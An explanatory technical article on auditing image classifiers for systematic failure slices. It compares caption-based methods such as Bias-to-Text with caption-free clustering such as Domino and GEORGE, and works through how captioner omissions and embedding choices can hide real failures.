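# Checking language-based model audits with diverse auditors, error clustering and human inspection

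## What can an audit that works through words fail to see?

Auditing a trained model means searching for the kinds of input on which it repeatedly fails, rather than for occasional mistakes. Average accuracy hides these repeated failures. *HiBug2* (2025), a method that automates audits of image models, compares auditing to failure analysis in engineering.

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset whose training photographs tend to show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A classifier can therefore do well in training by relying on the background instead of the bird. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard classifier's accuracy as 97.3% on average and 62.6% on the worst combination of bird and background.

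The classifier in this example is the *model under audit*. Waterbirds on land form a *failure slice*, a subset of inputs that share a property and on which the model does clearly worse than average. The background is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes. The *auditor* is the model or group of models that proposes hypotheses about the failures and checks them.

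Most auditors also rely on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input. Similar inputs have similar embeddings. A *text-aligned embedding* represents images and text in the same way, so a photograph of a forest lies close to the word "forest". One example is the embedding from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions.

According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), early audit methods grouped failures by closeness in an embedding and then described each group, whereas more recent ones generate tags first and sort the data by them. The newer approach is *language-first auditing*, which turns images into captions, tags or verbal hypotheses before searching for failure slices. It is attractive because its output is already a phrase that an engineer can act on. *HiBug2* also argues against the older approach on the grounds that popular embeddings tangle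 attributes together, which makes it hard to sort errors by any one of them. But a language-first audit can find only the failures that its captions, tags or hypotheses capture.

### Bias-to-Text, step by step

Kim and colleagues' method, Bias-to-Text, is an example of an audit that works through words. For each class, it collects the images that the classifier got wrong in a validation set, which consists of labelled images kept out of the training data. A *captioner*, a model that writes text descriptions of images, then describes each one. The default captioner is ClipCap, which is fast. An algorithm named YAKE then extracts up to twenty common keywords from the captions, each at most three words long.

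Some of these keywords fit every image of the class, failed or not. "Bird" turns up in the captions of misclassified birds because they are birds. So the last step uses CLIP to score each keyword *a* against the images:

score(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong images) − sim(*a*, correct images)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between the embedding of the keyword and the embeddings of the images. A positive score means that the keyword fits the errors better than the successes. The printed scores reach 7.01, but two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the scores were evidently multiplied by a constant.

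The table shows a few entries from Kim and colleagues' lists. The first class comes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that the classifier sorts into blond and not blond.

| Class | Accuracy on the whole class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| Blond | 86.0% | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| Blond | 86.0% | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |
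| Landbird | 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| Landbird | 89.9% | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% |
| Landbird | 89.9% | species in flight | −0.92 | 44.4% |
| Landbird | 89.9% | bird | −1.64 | 93.8% |

An engineer can identify the bias from the top of each list. The classifier misses blond men, with a *performance gap* (accuracy on the whole class minus accuracy on the described group) of 47.8 points, and it misses landbirds over water. Researchers already knew of both biases. The method also found failures that nobody had planted. On ImageNet, a large, general photo collection, a classifier recognised 30.0% of ants overall but only 20.9% of those associated with the keyword "flower", which it tended to mistake for bees.

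A list like this may contain a *false alarm*, a phrase that doesn't correspond to a real failure. Anyone who checks the phrase by measuring accuracy will find no drop and can cross it off. The list may also omit a real failure slice. This is a *silent miss*, and nothing on the list prompts anyone to check for it.

*GH-ESD* (2025) presents a method that states failure hypotheses as sentences. Its 102 hypotheses reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90 against failure slices known in advance, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging whether a hypothesis and a slice matched in meaning. About a quarter of the hypotheses were therefore false alarms, and a tenth of the known slices had no matching hypothesis. Outside a benchmark, an engineer can still measure precision by checking each hypothesis, but nobody can measure recall, because that would require a list of the slices the audit missed.

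### Where a real failure drops out

An audit that works through words can first lose information in the caption. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on detailed captioning, gives the example "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp". The caption is true, but it omits the cat's markings, the lamp's ceramic base, a spiral-bound notebook and the grain of the wood. If the model under audit makes errors on images with spiral-bound notebooks, keyword extraction cannot reveal this from such captions.

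*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible detail is lost when models describe images in words. The study used 346 images with 25,650 multiple-choice questions about visible details, about 74 per image, and had 13 vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) describe each image in detail. A separate language model then answered the questions from the description alone, and could reply that the description did not mention the point. It gave that reply to 26% of the questions when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the captions, the best result of the 13, and to 64% with GPT-4o, the worst. When it did choose an answer, it was right about 93% of the time, whichever model had written the description. So the captions seldom misled the reader, and their main fault was leaving things out. All the models did poorly on counts, camera angle, and attributes such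 as colour or texture.

Huang and colleagues stress that these figures depend on the reader, since a cautious reader abstains more often. The figures may also overstate the captioners' performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, which human annotators then accepted, edited or deleted, so the test probably omits details that neither model noticed.

An audit that works through words can miss a failure because the descriptions leave out a relevant feature. In *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2024) cluster the noun phrases in a dataset's captions and look for features that occur together unusually often. One set of human-written face captions covered only bangs, eyeglasses, beard, smile and age, and the method found few correlations in it. With captions from a vision-language model, it linked receding hairlines to grey hair.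 A classifier for receding hairlines was 18.6% accurate on receding hairlines with dark hair and more than 99% accurate on those with grey hair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the biases the method discovers "are limited to features included in textual descriptions".

Bias-to-Text has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues compared five captioners, ClipCap did not produce "ocean" for the misclassified landbirds, though three of the other four did. (The landbird list in the table above does include "ocean", so the two results disagree.) ClipCap did produce "beach" and "lake", so an audit using it would still have found the water background, but it would have missed a failure that showed up only in a word ClipCap left out. ClipCap's captions for chest X-rays were nonsense, including "broken nose", and Kim and colleagues conclude that such images need a specially trained captioner.

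Second, an audit can miss a failure when it turns descriptions into hypotheses, even if the captions contain the clue. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a current caption-first audit for image search, which compares what appears in a model's top-ranked images with what appears in the whole dataset. A language model extracts objects and descriptors of at most two words from the captions, and the audit keeps only those that occur at least ten times. The paper proves that a captioner with uneven habits still gives the right direction of a bias, provided that it detects the thing in question better than chance. However, the search covers only what is in the captioner's vocabulary, and the limits on frequency and length exclude rare objects and conditions that take a whole phrase to state, such as a bird half hidden behind reeds.

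Combinations of features are even harder to find. Zhang and colleagues examine features only in pairs. *GH-ESD* compared sentence-like hypotheses with combinations of tags, and found that the tags tended to be general descriptions that lacked the specific context of the failure. The sentences did better but still failed to propose a tenth of the known slices. People had already defined those slices for a benchmark, whereas a real audit may face failures that people don't think to write down.

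Third, the auditor may have the right phrase but fail to connect it with the images. Among landbirds, "species in flight" has an accuracy of 44.4%, the same as "ocean", yet its score is −0.92. Among the blond faces, "player" has a lower accuracy than "man" but scores 0.42, well under the cut-off of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues use when labelling individual images with keywords. The lists don't include group sizes, and these groups may be tiny (four right out of nine gives 44.4%), so neither is necessarily a real slice.

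The formula does show, however, how a real failure would get a low score. In an invented class of 1,000 bird images with 100 errors, suppose that 80 of the errors and 270 of the 900 successes have a forest background, while 6 errors and 4 successes show a bird in flight. The classifier is right on 77% of the forest images but only 40% of the birds in flight, so flight is a much worse failure. If a keyword raises the similarity by the same amount wherever it applies, its score is proportional to its share of the errors minus its share of the successes. The forest scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and flight scores 0.06 − 0.004 = 0.056, about a ninth as much. The averaging favours failures that account for many errors over rare ones, even when the rare ones are more severe.

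In Waterbirds, which has one dominant bias by design, the score followed severity closely. For the waterbird class, the correlation between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on the matching images was −0.95. Kim and colleagues also got consistent rankings when they replaced CLIP with three other scoring models. This is reassuring about CLIP, but the averaging stayed the same in these tests. The researchers concede that any scoring model may fail to capture how well an image and a text match.

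### How often auditing models overlook an error

All this would matter less if the models doing the describing and judging reliably noticed what they were shown. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FOCUS, a benchmark for evaluators, which are vision-language models that grade the output of other models. Evaluators do not search for failure slices, so the evidence about auditing is indirect, but an auditor must also notice that something is wrong.

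Khan and colleagues took 600 questions about images and 750 image-generation prompts from existing benchmarks and had Gemini models produce a good output for each. The same models then inserted errors of 40 kinds, such as changing a Dalmatian to a Labrador, pointing a shadow towards the light, or misspelling a shop sign as "COEFEE". Human annotators reviewed every altered output and classified it as a valid error, as too obvious or nonsensical to use, or as a harmless change that should not lower the score. This produced more than 4,000 instances, which were graded by four evaluators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

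| How the evaluator judged | What counted as a miss | Valid errors missed, text about an image | Valid errors missed, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output alone | The score did not change | 25–48% | 32–56% |
| Good and flawed output side by side | It did not pick the good one | 12–23% | 18–36% |
| Against a good reference | The flawed output got a perfect score | 15–22% | 22–30% |

The ranges cover the four evaluators and, in the first two rows, four prompt styles. Side-by-side comparison did best, but an auditor seldom has a flawless version of an output to compare it with, so the first row is probably closer to a real audit.

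That row may overstate detection. With the plainest prompt, the evaluators' scores for text stayed the same on 32–44% of the valid errors and 43–50% of the harmless changes. Because the scores moved on at least half of the harmless changes, some of the apparent detections are probably noise. Asking for more reasoning did not consistently help. Evaluators sometimes mentioned an error in their written justification but left the score unchanged, and counting those mentions as detections improved the rates only marginally.

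Evaluators missed some kinds of error more often than others. When they scored a single text, they had most trouble with errors about objects, attributes and positions and with errors of meaning or context. In generated images, they had most trouble with violations of physics and common sense. This unevenness creates a *blind spot*, a kind of failure that an auditor misses systematically, however many inputs it gets. Random misses would average out over a thousand images of the same slice. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the flawed answers and also had the lowest miss rates in the side-by-side comparison of texts. The experiment cannot rule out that familiarity with its own kind of error helped it.

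### Which check is aimed at which loss

*Diverse auditors* are captioners or hypothesis-writing models from different *model families*, which are groups of models that share a developer, a base model or an architecture. Using them is meant to reduce the first two losses, since one model may mention or propose what another leaves out. Kim and colleagues suggest combining a few captioners for that reason, and Parent and colleagues suggest pooling the vocabulary of several.

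*Caption-free clustering* groups errors by how close their images are in an embedding space, before any group is named. The 2022 method Domino does this with CLIP. This approach is meant to catch patterns that captions omit, because it groups the images without using captions. It is also meant to avoid failures of text matching, because it doesn't need a phrase to find the images in a group. *Human inspection* shows people unlabeled groups of errors. It is meant to catch patterns that no model proposes, since a person may recognise what the images share even when no auditor has described it.

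## When does a flawed captioner still point to the right failure?

All three checks take extra work, and a defender of language-first auditing can argue that engineers rarely need them. An audit compares two groups of images, so it doesn't have to describe every image correctly. A captioner that misses half of all hats misses them in both groups, so the group with more hats still gets more captions that mention hats. The five captioners that Kim and colleagues compared differed on finer words, but all produced major keywords such as "man", "forest" and "beach".

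### Why captioning errors can cancel out

The proof by Parent and colleagues makes this intuition exact. Take one feature, such as a hat. Let α be the captioner's true-positive rate, which is the share of images with a hat whose captions mention one. Let β be its false-positive rate, the share of images without a hat whose captions mention one anyway. If a fraction *p* of the images in a group show a hat, the expected share of captions that mention hats is

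α*p* + β(1 − *p*) = β + (α − β)*p*

Now write this down for the failing images and for the correct ones, and subtract. The lone β is the same in both groups and drops out:

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

If α is larger than β, the observed difference has the same sign as the true one, even when α and β vary from feature to feature. Parent and colleagues apply this to top-ranked images and the whole dataset, but the algebra is the same for failing and correct images.

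Medical statisticians know the factor α − β as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalysed a trial of sildenafil in which a questionnaire classified men as responders or non-responders with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88. It classified 48% of treated men and 14% of the placebo group as responders, a difference of 34 points. Dividing by 0.85 (0.97 + 0.88 − 1) gives a corrected difference of about 40 points. The measurement error made the drug look weaker than it was but didn't reverse the result.

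### What the experiments support

Parent and colleagues tested their method on up to 2,000 images per concept, mostly with a small captioner called BLIP. They reported a feature only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero and, in most cases, its frequency differed by at least five percentage points.

In their most convincing experiment, they planted a bias by turning a random half of a set of television photographs grey, then had CLIP rank the set for the word "expensive". The top 20 contained no grey images, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries, and the method picked out "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. When they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, grey images came back at roughly their normal rate. This is good evidence that the method works on a feature that captioners readily mention. Greyness covers the whole picture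 and there is a common phrase for it, so α was probably high.

The researchers also swapped captioners. The frequencies they got from BLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL all tracked the true frequencies, both on jewellery with labels such as "ring" and "necklace" and on photographs with the label "happy". These features, too, are prominent.

A third experiment tested whether associations found in one set of face photographs, FairFace, also appeared in another, UTKFace. The direction agreed in 14 of 15 cases. Parent and colleagues conclude that the associations belong to the model under audit. However, if the same captioner described both sets, its own tendencies would also appear in both. Some of the agreement is also weak, since "shirt" was over-represented by 6.1 points in FairFace but only 0.4 in UTKFace. On Waterbirds, the method often extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the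 test images. This shows that the captions include backgrounds, but it doesn't compare two groups.

Finally, they trained a classifier to predict whether CLIP would rank an image in the top 5% for a query, using only the image's similarity to 16 of the reported features. The average AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 over six queries. A baseline adapted from Domino scored between 0.72 and 0.86. With only two features, the new method's score fell to 0.56 on jewellery. AUROC measures how well the features predict the ranking, so an audit could score well and still miss a bias that doesn't appear in its captions.

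### How much of the difference is left

The proof concerns the direction of the difference, but an audit also needs the difference to be large enough to notice. Suppose a feature is 40 points more common in the failing images than in the correct ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the audit measures a difference of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.01, the sign is still right, but the measured difference is only 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004.

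Parent and colleagues also prove that, for the top 100 out of 2,000 images, the observed difference falls within about 0.15 of its expected value with 95% probability, despite sampling noise. A difference of 0.18 is larger than that margin. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.004 takes about 13,500 images in each group if the feature is in 60% of the failing images and 20% of the correct ones. Few engineers have that many failures of a single class. Even with unlimited images, a five-point threshold would discard the feature. If the true difference is 0.4, α must exceed β by at least 0.125 for the feature to pass.

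In practice, α varies a lot with the kind of feature. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *What Is a Good Caption?*, collected nearly 11,000 images and videos, marked one element in each, and checked whether captions from 13 models mentioned it. The table shows the range across models for still images.

| Kind of element | Captions that mention it at all | Captions that get it right |
|---|---|---|
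| Type of object | 95–98% | 74–86% |
| Written text | 74–93% | 65–89% |
| Colour of an object | 57–77% | 50–68% |
| Position relative to something else | 52–69% | 46–61% |
| Number of objects | 27–55% | 20–40% |
| Identity of a character | 5–68% | 4–38% |

For most of these, α is high enough for the defence to hold. The figures for object types are probably optimistic, because Liu and colleagues took the objects from lists written by three captioning models, which left out any object that all three missed. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones omit less, although Huang and colleagues found that counts were still a weak point in 2026.

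Better captioners help. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads captions to work out what a classifier gets wrong. After correction, accuracy on the worst group was highest with GPT-4o's captions and lowest with ClipCap's. Asking about a feature directly also helps. When Liu and colleagues' larger models answered a question correctly, their own captions had left out or misdescribed the answer 25–43% of the time. An engineer who suspects that counts matter can therefore ask for counts, but this doesn't help with features that nobody suspects.

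### When the mention rate differs between the groups

The derivation uses a single α for both groups, so it covers *non-differential* misclassification, where the error rates are the same in the groups under comparison. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes this from *differential* misclassification, where the error rates differ.

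To see what happens otherwise, suppose a feature is in 30% of the correct images and 60% of the failing ones, and the captioner never reports it when it is absent, so β = 0.

| Mention rate, correct images | Mention rate, failing images | Captions with the feature, correct | Captions with the feature, failing | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 18% | 36% | +18 points |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
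| 60% | 25% | 18% | 15% | −3 points |

In the middle row, images whose captions mention the feature have the same accuracy as the whole class, so checking the accuracy of the phrase doesn't reveal the failure either. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of zero difference. In the last row, the audit links the feature to success. If the two groups are the same size, the captioner in the middle row mentions the feature in 40% of the images that contain it, so it easily passes the α > β test when measured on the whole dataset.

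When β is zero, the sign stays correct only if the feature's frequency rises among the failures by a larger factor than its mention rate falls. If the feature is twice as common in the failing images, halving the mention rate hides the difference. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows a smaller version of this effect in simulations. When a test detected 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio was about 9% too high. Swapping the two rates made it about 4% too low.

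Fairness auditors face a closely related problem when they use a classifier to guess people's unknown gender or race. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) prove that the audit can be completely wrong even with the most accurate classifier possible. They construct a case in which the audited model has no bias but the audit gives the maximum bias of 1. Classifiers with nearly equal accuracy also led to very different estimates on a real dataset for predicting income, where the true gap between the genders was −0.115. A classifier with 84.5% accuracy gave an estimate of −0.124, and one with 83.8% accuracy gave −0.205. For their main analysis, Awasthi and colleagues assume that, among people with the same true label and gender, the classifier's errors are independent of the model's predictions. They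 note that this would hold if the classifier and the model relied on unrelated features or if the classifier's errors were random.

The counterexample only partly applies to Bias-to-Text. A feature that appears in 18% of the failing images' captions could still make its keyword list. It would then get a high score if CLIP recognised it equally well in both groups, but a lower score if CLIP, like the captioner, recognised it less well in the failing images.

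### Why a captioner might fail on the same images

A captioner and an image classifier both work from the pixels, so a photograph that is hard for one, for example because of poor image quality, is often hard for the other. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, had four models caption 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. A caption counted as correct only if it got key details such as the brand and variety right. GPT-4.1 was right 98.5% of the time on clear photographs and 74.9% of the time on photographs with problems such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Molmo fell from 86.8% to 36.1%.

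Classifiers also get worse on difficult images. In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025), six classifiers lost accuracy as generated images of the same subject went from easy to hard. The images a classifier gets wrong will therefore tend to be harder than the ones it gets right.

A rough calculation suggests that image quality alone can hide a large failure from a weaker captioner, while a strong captioner keeps most of the difference. The calculation uses the feature from the table, which appears in 30% of the correct images and 60% of the failing ones, and assumes that 10% of the correct images and 80% of the failing ones are of poor quality. If the captioner mentions the feature as often as GPT-4.1 identified products, the true difference of 30 points shrinks to about 19. With Molmo's rates it shrinks to about 3, which is below Parent and colleagues'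 five-point threshold. The shares of poor images are invented, and identifying a product is only a stand-in for mentioning a feature.

Crowded or unusual scenes can have a similar effect. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), older captioners overlooked objects much more often in complex social scenes than in everyday photographs. Captions that omit details can also be more likely to include invented ones. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), four of the six video captioners made factual errors more often in captions that also left something out. For Qwen3.8-27B, 67.6% of captions with omissions contained factual errors, against 41.3% of those without. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 showed no clear difference. Where omissions and invented details rise together, α falls and β rises on the same images, which shrinks the observed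 difference further.

The captioner and the model under audit may even share a component. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested models on pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost identically although they are visibly different, such as the same dog facing left and facing right. People answered 95.7% of simple questions about these pairs correctly, while most of the models did worse than guessing. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP to process images, tended to be weak on the same visual patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 over nine patterns. LLaVA-1.5 is one of Parent and colleagues' captioners, and CLIP is one of the models they audit. A detail that CLIP cannot represent may therefore affect the search results without appearing in the captions.

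This overlap isn't universal. In *AnchorScore* (2026), CLIP and multimodal models agreed on which classes were hard, but their agreement with a ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier trained on labels, was close to zero. So a captioner may be a safer auditor for a conventional classifier than for a model built on CLIP. But difficulty by class is weak evidence about blur, which can affect any class. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), all the classifiers got the same 823 skin images wrong, when at most about three would be expected by chance, so some of the difficulty may come from the images themselves.

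An audit that works through captions therefore needs a further check when captions almost never mention the feature, or when the captioner's omissions correlate with the errors of the model under audit. More images can help in the first case but not in the second. An engineer can't rule out either case by reading the captions, because measuring α in each group means labelling the feature by hand, which requires knowing what the feature is. *VLSlice* (2023), which presents an interactive tool for finding biased groups of images, lists similar limits. The tool can't find biases concerning subjects that its underlying model fails to identify, such as "two people" for a model that can't count, or biases that coincide with the model's own.

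## How does clustering errors before naming them work?

Caption-free clustering names a group of errors only after finding it, so the search itself has to work without words.

### Domino's three steps

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from a trained classifier and a labelled validation set. It first turns each image into an embedding *z*. For ordinary photographs, the embedding comes from CLIP, and a standard compression method shortens it to 128 numbers. The only other inputs are the image's true label *y* and the classifier's prediction *ŷ*, so an engineer can audit a model available only through an API.

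The second step finds the groups with a *mixture model*, a statistical model that assumes the data came from several hidden groups and estimates which image belongs to which. Domino chooses the groups *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on that make the following quantity, the log-likelihood, as large as possible:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) · P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · [P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)]^γ

Here *i* runs over the images and *j* over the groups. The terms do the following:

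- P(*S*ⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to group *j*.
- P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is high when the image lies near the centre of the group. Each group is a bell-shaped cloud in the embedding space, with its own centre and its own spread in every dimension. This term makes the members of a group resemble one another.
- P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is how common the image's true label is within the group, and P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is how common the classifier's prediction is. These two terms gather images with the same kind of mistake, such as buses that the classifier calls trucks.
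- The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count against the embedding.

The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the model. It estimates the probability that each image belongs to each group, uses those probabilities to recalculate the groups' centres, spreads and frequencies, and repeats both steps to increase the log-likelihood.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried a simpler method that adds the classifier's loss (a number that is high when the prediction is badly wrong) to each embedding and then runs ordinary clustering. It often failed, probably because one extra number made little difference among so many others. When they started their own method from ordinary clusters of the embeddings, the groups mixed errors with correct predictions, so they start instead with groups in which nearly all the images share one true label and one prediction.

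Domino fits 25 groups and ranks them by how much each group's mix of predictions differs from its mix of true labels. In its third step, it describes the top-ranked groups in words.

### A glare that no caption mentions

Suppose a validation set contains 1,000 photographs of buses, and the classifier labels 150 of them as trucks. Fifty of the photographs have lens glare, and the classifier gets 40 of those wrong. The error rate is 15% overall, 80% with glare and 11.6% without it (110 errors in 950 images). The captioner's descriptions cover the buses, streets and people but never the glare.

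Glare is in 27% of the errors (40 of 150) and 1% of the correct images (10 of 850), so the true difference is about 25 points. The captioner never mentions glare, so α and β are both zero and the captions show no difference. No keyword will do better unless glare tends to occur with something the captions mention, such as sunshine.

Now suppose that the embedding places the glare images close together. The mixture model can make them a group of their own, because 50 neighbouring images with a high error rate fit better as one group than with the rest of the data. All the true labels in this group are "bus", but only 20% of the predictions are. Domino ranks groups by adding up the gaps for every class, which gives 0.8 for "bus" and 0.8 for "truck", a total of 1.6. The remaining images score 0.23, so the glare group ranks first without needing a description.

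The ranking has a weakness too, because opposite errors can cancel out. If a group consists of 20 buses that the classifier calls trucks and 20 trucks that it calls buses, half of the labels are "bus" and so are half of the predictions. The group scores zero even though every prediction in it is wrong. Domino's groups tend to contain one kind of mistake, so this case is unlikely but possible.

This works only if the embedding encodes glare. If it instead places each glare image next to an image of a similar bus without glare, the 50 glare images scatter across the groups. With 25 groups of 40 images, a group would hold two glare images on average, and no group would stand out.

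### How γ changes the groups

With γ = 0, the clustering ignores labels and predictions and uses only visual similarity. The groups may be coherent but unrelated to errors, such as red buses and blue buses. With a very large γ, the embedding has little effect and the groups become "all the errors" and "all the correct images". Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They advise lowering it when the groups seem incoherent and raising it when the classifier does no worse on them than elsewhere.

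The bus example shows how much depends on the embedding. Let *d* be the distance between the centre of the glare images and the centre of the others, in units of the spread within each group. Suppose that both groups have the same spread and that the image in question lies at the centre of its own group. If the model has already estimated the two error rates correctly, the odds that the image belongs to the glare group are

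odds = (50 / 950) × *r*^γ × e^(±*d*²/2)

The plus sign applies to an image with glare and the minus sign to one without. The factor *r* compares how common the classifier's prediction is in the two groups. It is 0.80 / 0.116 = 6.9 for a misclassified image and 0.20 / 0.884 = 0.23 for a correct one. The table gives the resulting probability that an image ends up in the glare group.

| Separation *d* | γ | Glare, misclassified | Glare, correct | No glare, misclassified |
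|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 83% | 83% | under 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 97% | 52% | under 1% |
| 3 | 10 | about 100% | about 0% | about 100% |
| 7 | 10 | about 100% | over 99% | under 1% |

With γ = 10, the factor of 6.9 grows to about 250 million. At a separation of 3, this outweighs the embedding, and the "glare" group contains all 150 errors, only 27% of which have glare. At a separation of 7, the same γ returns almost exactly the 50 glare images. A high γ is therefore less extreme than it looks when the embedding separates the images well. With 128 dimensions, many small differences can add up to a large separation, while the prediction contributes only one term. But an engineer can't tell from an incoherent group alone whether γ is too high or the embedding doesn't capture the feature.

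### Where language comes back

The first two steps don't need captions of the audited images. The third step uses language to describe each group. Domino averages the embeddings of the group's images and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, so that the result represents what is special about the group rather than the class itself, such as "bus". It then compares this difference with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest one. This works only if the image embeddings are aligned with text embeddings.

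The phrases come from a list the engineer prepares. For face photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps in thirty templates, such as "a photo of a … woman", and kept the 10,000 most plausible results. For ImageNet, they used the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, they used about 160,000 passages from radiologists' reports.

Each group gets the closest phrase on the list, even if none fits. If the list has nothing for lens glare, the glare group may be named "sunlight" or something unrelated. A bad name does less damage here than in a language-first audit because the engineer can still look at the 50 images and their error rate. That advantage disappears if the audit passes on only the phrase and discards the group.

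### Why "caption-free" comes in degrees

An embedding can contain traces of language even when no captioner is involved, because of how the network that produced it was trained. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. Its training rewarded encoding whatever helped match a picture with its own text, which gave little reward for details that people seldom write down.

CLIP's embedding still differs from a caption, which either contains a word or doesn't. The embedding has hundreds of continuous values and can retain a weak trace of something that texts rarely mention. But the table above suggests that a weak trace may not be enough. Some features leave hardly any trace, such as the direction a dog faces in the photographs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*. If a classifier failed on dogs facing left, Domino with CLIP would probably miss it.

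Eyuboglu and colleagues say that the texts used to train a new text-aligned embedding must describe the inputs sufficiently and include information about features that might correlate with the label. This is close to requiring a captioner with a high α. Their X-ray embeddings, trained on radiologists' reports, may capture medical findings well but may be less likely to encode a mark left by the scanner, which a radiologist wouldn't normally report. They leave to future work the questions of what kinds of error a biased embedding would miss and whether it would make some under-represented groups harder to find.

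Other embeddings involve less language. BiT is an image network that learned from photographs with category labels. These labels only name what an image shows, so the training does little to make BiT encode glare unless glare helps it recognise the category. DINOv3 learned from images without labels or text, so it has no direct source of language blind spots, but it can have other kinds. Training of this type usually teaches a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture, so the network may learn to ignore some of the alterations, such as blur.

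The model under audit also produces its own embedding, the activations in its last layer before the prediction. The model was trained with the task's labels and perhaps nothing else.

| Embedding | What its training rewarded | Language blind spot it could inherit | Other likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and other text-aligned embeddings | Matching images with their texts | Details that people rarely write down | Details too fine for the network |
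| BiT | Recognising labelled categories | Differences within a category that has a single name | Rare kinds of image |
| DINOv3 | Consistent embeddings for the same picture | None directly | Alterations that the training taught it to ignore |
| The audited model's last layer | Predicting the labels of the task | Differences that the task's labels don't name | Features that the model itself can't tell apart |

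### Using the audited model's own activations

The audit in the last row relies on the model's own activations, and it may work even though it seems bound to share the model's blind spots. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A classifier's prediction depends only on the activations in its last layer. If images with and without glare had exactly the same distribution there, the classifier would do equally well on both. So if it does worse on glare, the two kinds of image must be separable to some degree, and a larger accuracy gap means more separation.

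The argument is sound, but it guarantees less than an auditor needs. In the bus example, the separation could be only that 80% of the glare images lie on the wrong side of the boundary between "bus" and "truck", where the other 110 errors also lie. The activations would then show which images are errors, which the auditor already knows, but not that 40 of them belong together.

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, clusters the examples in each class by their last-layer representations. They found that standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and small groups are often the ones with low accuracy. GEORGE therefore divides the data into more clusters than seem necessary and then filters out the spurious ones. It uses the clusters to retrain the classifier to do better on the worst one, but they are also useful for an audit.

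On a set of skin photographs, GEORGE found a group of benign images that were mostly hard for doctors to diagnose, although the dataset's labels didn't mark this subclass and the method wasn't told to look for it. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into further clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the images came from patients who had needed a biopsy for a diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign images had no patch and 0.875 when they came from patients who had needed a biopsy.

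Clustering worked less well on face photographs. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but blond men made up only 14% of the cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from BiT, an outside model, instead of the classifier's own activations, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, which contained 68% of them. The BiT embeddings were clearly better here, but on the other datasets, retraining worked better with clusters from the classifier's activations. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a classifier's activations were generally worse than CLIP's embeddings but came close when the failure involved a spurious feature. That makes sense, because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it.

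Impure clusters also make a failure look milder. On Waterbirds, the true accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 63.3%, but the accuracy on GEORGE's worst cluster was 76.8%. An engineer who saw only the clusters would notice the failure, since overall accuracy was much higher, but would underestimate its severity.

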